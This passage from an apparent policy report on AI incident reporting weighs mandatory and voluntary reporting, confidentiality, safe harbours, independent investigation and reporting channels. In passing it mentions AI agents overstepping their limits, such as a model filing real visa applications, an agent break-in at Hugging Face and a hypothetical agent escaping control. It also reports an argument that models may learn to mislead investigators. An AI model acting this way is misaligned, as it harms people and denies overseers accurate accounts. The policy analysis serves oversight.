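Several proposals combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends requiring reports of certain incidents and leaving reports of others voluntary. A speaker in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require companies to report deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but let them choose whether to report near misses. This division is reasonable if companies take part in voluntary reporting, though the railway example suggests they may not.

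Financial incentives could encourage developers to report candidly and share lessons. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. For example, a company might deposit $50 million and recover $10 million a year for five years. Someone would still have to judge whether a company was acting in good faith, and a company with something to hide could decline to join.

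### Confidential or public?

Confidentiality is easiest to defend for technical details that could help an attacker. Security researchers usually wait to publish a flaw until the software maker has fixed it. But Wei and Heim point out that developers can't always fix a model's behaviour the way they can patch ordinary software, so waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing.

Public disclosure has benefits that private reporting lacks. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face break-in came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Anthropic began searching its old test runs two days after OpenAI's public announcement. A notice that gave the date, the victim's industry and what the agent did would have let other developers start a similar search without teaching anyone how to repeat the attack.

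Some critics think AI incidents already get too much publicity. The blog post *Profitable Panic* argues that the press covers them the way it covers plane crashes, while nobody reports how often the systems work normally. It also argues that the leading developers benefit from warnings about the dangers of their own technology. The complaint about missing base rates is fair, but the companies hold most of the data needed to calculate them. The complaint therefore supports publishing the number of runs alongside the number of incidents more than it supports keeping incidents secret.

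Removing names, which works for pilots, would protect frontier developers less because there are so few of them.

### Protection from liability

In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could obtain the reports in a lawsuit. Kara recommends piloting *safe harbours*, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. IAPS supports similar protection in a regulatory scheme.

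The survey is only modest evidence for this because it measured what individual doctors said they would do, not what companies did. Immunity is also open to a serious objection on behalf of victims. If an agent destroys a clinic's records and the developer gains immunity by reporting it, the clinic bears the loss from the developer's mistake. A careless company might even count on quick reporting to protect it from liability.

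A safe harbour can be narrower than that. It could protect the report but not the underlying facts, so that the clinic couldn't quote it in court but could still demand the agent's logs and sue. A legislature could also limit protection to companies that had preserved their evidence and told the victim promptly, and exclude deliberate violations, as in aviation. But narrower protection will reassure a company's lawyers less, which is a good reason to run a pilot first and compare reports made with and without the protection.

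*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with two alternatives: immunity for developers that accept audits and disclose more, and no-fault schemes that compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A no-fault fund could pay the clinic even if the developer were immune. But it would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the next incident unless developers with worse records had to pay more into the fund.

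Penalties still matter. In the same Buie-Moltz article, Chris Parker, another business professor at Virginia, compares AI incidents to product recalls, where companies need both an incentive to disclose defects and a credible penalty for ignoring them. The comparison is imperfect because a carmaker can identify and replace a faulty part, while an AI system may behave differently with each set of instructions.

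A safe harbour also can't recover evidence that a company never kept, so Kara wants rules on which data developers must preserve. Ezell and colleagues suggest three kinds: logs of the agent's activity, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. Some of this would contain users' private data. Sidhu and colleagues caution that attackers can sometimes identify people even in data a company has tried to anonymise, so a rule should set a deletion date as well as a minimum period for keeping the logs.

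### Independent investigation

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, describes the approach behind California's SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

SB 53 is weaker when it comes to checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but state officials have had similar difficulty finding out whether anyone complies.

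Kara would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. One possible model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents but can't regulate or fine anyone. Companies involved in an accident can take part in the investigation, and they have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to the findings.

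Someone investigating an AI incident would look for several kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues divide them into system factors, such as training and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. In one incident, an Anthropic model filed real visa applications after the practice form failed to load. The broken form was a contextual factor, and treating the real form as a substitute looks like a cognitive error. Training might also have rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means, which would be a system factor. An outsider could test the training explanation only with Anthropic's internal records, which public incident databases don't contain.

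Legal access alone won't settle every case. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not establish whether particular training runs had caused it, partly because of the limits on their work. Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that training by reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists lack reliable methods for reducing that incentive. Investigators would therefore need records that the model couldn't change, such as network logs.

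Investigators also need to know whose agent they are investigating. Kara recommends more reliable ways to connect an agent to the company responsible for it, which could have saved Hugging Face several days of uncertainty. But a universal identifier for agents might also let companies track people who use them for private purposes, so it would be safer if only the developer or an authorised investigator could match an identifier to a user.

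Companies can object to the cost and to letting outsiders see trade secrets, but the cost need not be large. Five investigations a year, each taking four people three months, would require 60 person-months, or five full-time investigators. Finding qualified people without conflicts of interest may be harder. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and says that all three did their work before moving, but the moves still show how small the field is. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting and minimising such conflicts.

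### One recipient or several?

From January 2027, a developer whose agent escaped its operator's control and seriously injured someone might have to notify the AI Office, Cal OES, DIGIT and two Illinois authorities. The federal guidance adds voluntary channels for sharing information with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Reporting requirements could multiply as they have in cybersecurity, where 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45, some of which overlap. Filling out each extra form takes time away from responding to the incident, and the resulting records are hard to combine.

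One remedy is a common standard, such as the one Delaney proposes for reporting the risks of internal use under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. Another is a single place to send reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center accepts reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards each one to the right agency.

If a regulator runs the single inbox, engineers who would talk to a body like NASA may keep quiet, because the regulator can fine their employer. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. The Frontier Model Forum says companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange exposes them to reporting duties. On this evidence, it would be better to have one inbox for mandatory reports and a separate confidential channel for voluntary ones, run by a body with no power to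 punish.

A report sent to one office can still be shared with others. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, because the federal government is better equipped to handle threats to national security. They also note that the EU AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, so it makes sense to share technical details only with agencies that can act on them.

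### Reports from outside the frontier companies

All these choices depend on the developer being able to see what its model does. Matias and Zhang argue in an October 2026 memo on New York's law that developers often won't be able to, because a company has trouble observing incidents with a model whose weights it has published. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

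They also think that training compute is a poor test of who should report, because a small model with access to a bank account can do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. They would instead consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and would collect reports from companies throughout the supply chain. In one study of an emergency department, staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found others that staff had not reported.

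Requiring everyone who uses an agent to report incidents would put a heavy burden on small businesses and bring in many ordinary product complaints. Matias and Zhang call for infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, and for common standards for what reports should contain. A small shop could, for instance, press a button to send the agent's recent activity to the agent's supplier, which would pass on only the serious cases. Nuclear reporting has similar layers, but here the supplier would be deciding whether to report on its own product, so the shop would also need a way to report directly to the authorities.

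More reports will not help much if nobody acts on them. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting information does not reduce risk by itself, and the Frontier Model Forum says that a reporting mandate does not create the capacity to respond. Kara proposes that developers write a plan to fix each failure, and that officials check that developers carry out the plans and share the lessons across the industry. The officials would need enough expertise to judge whether an engineering change is likely to work.
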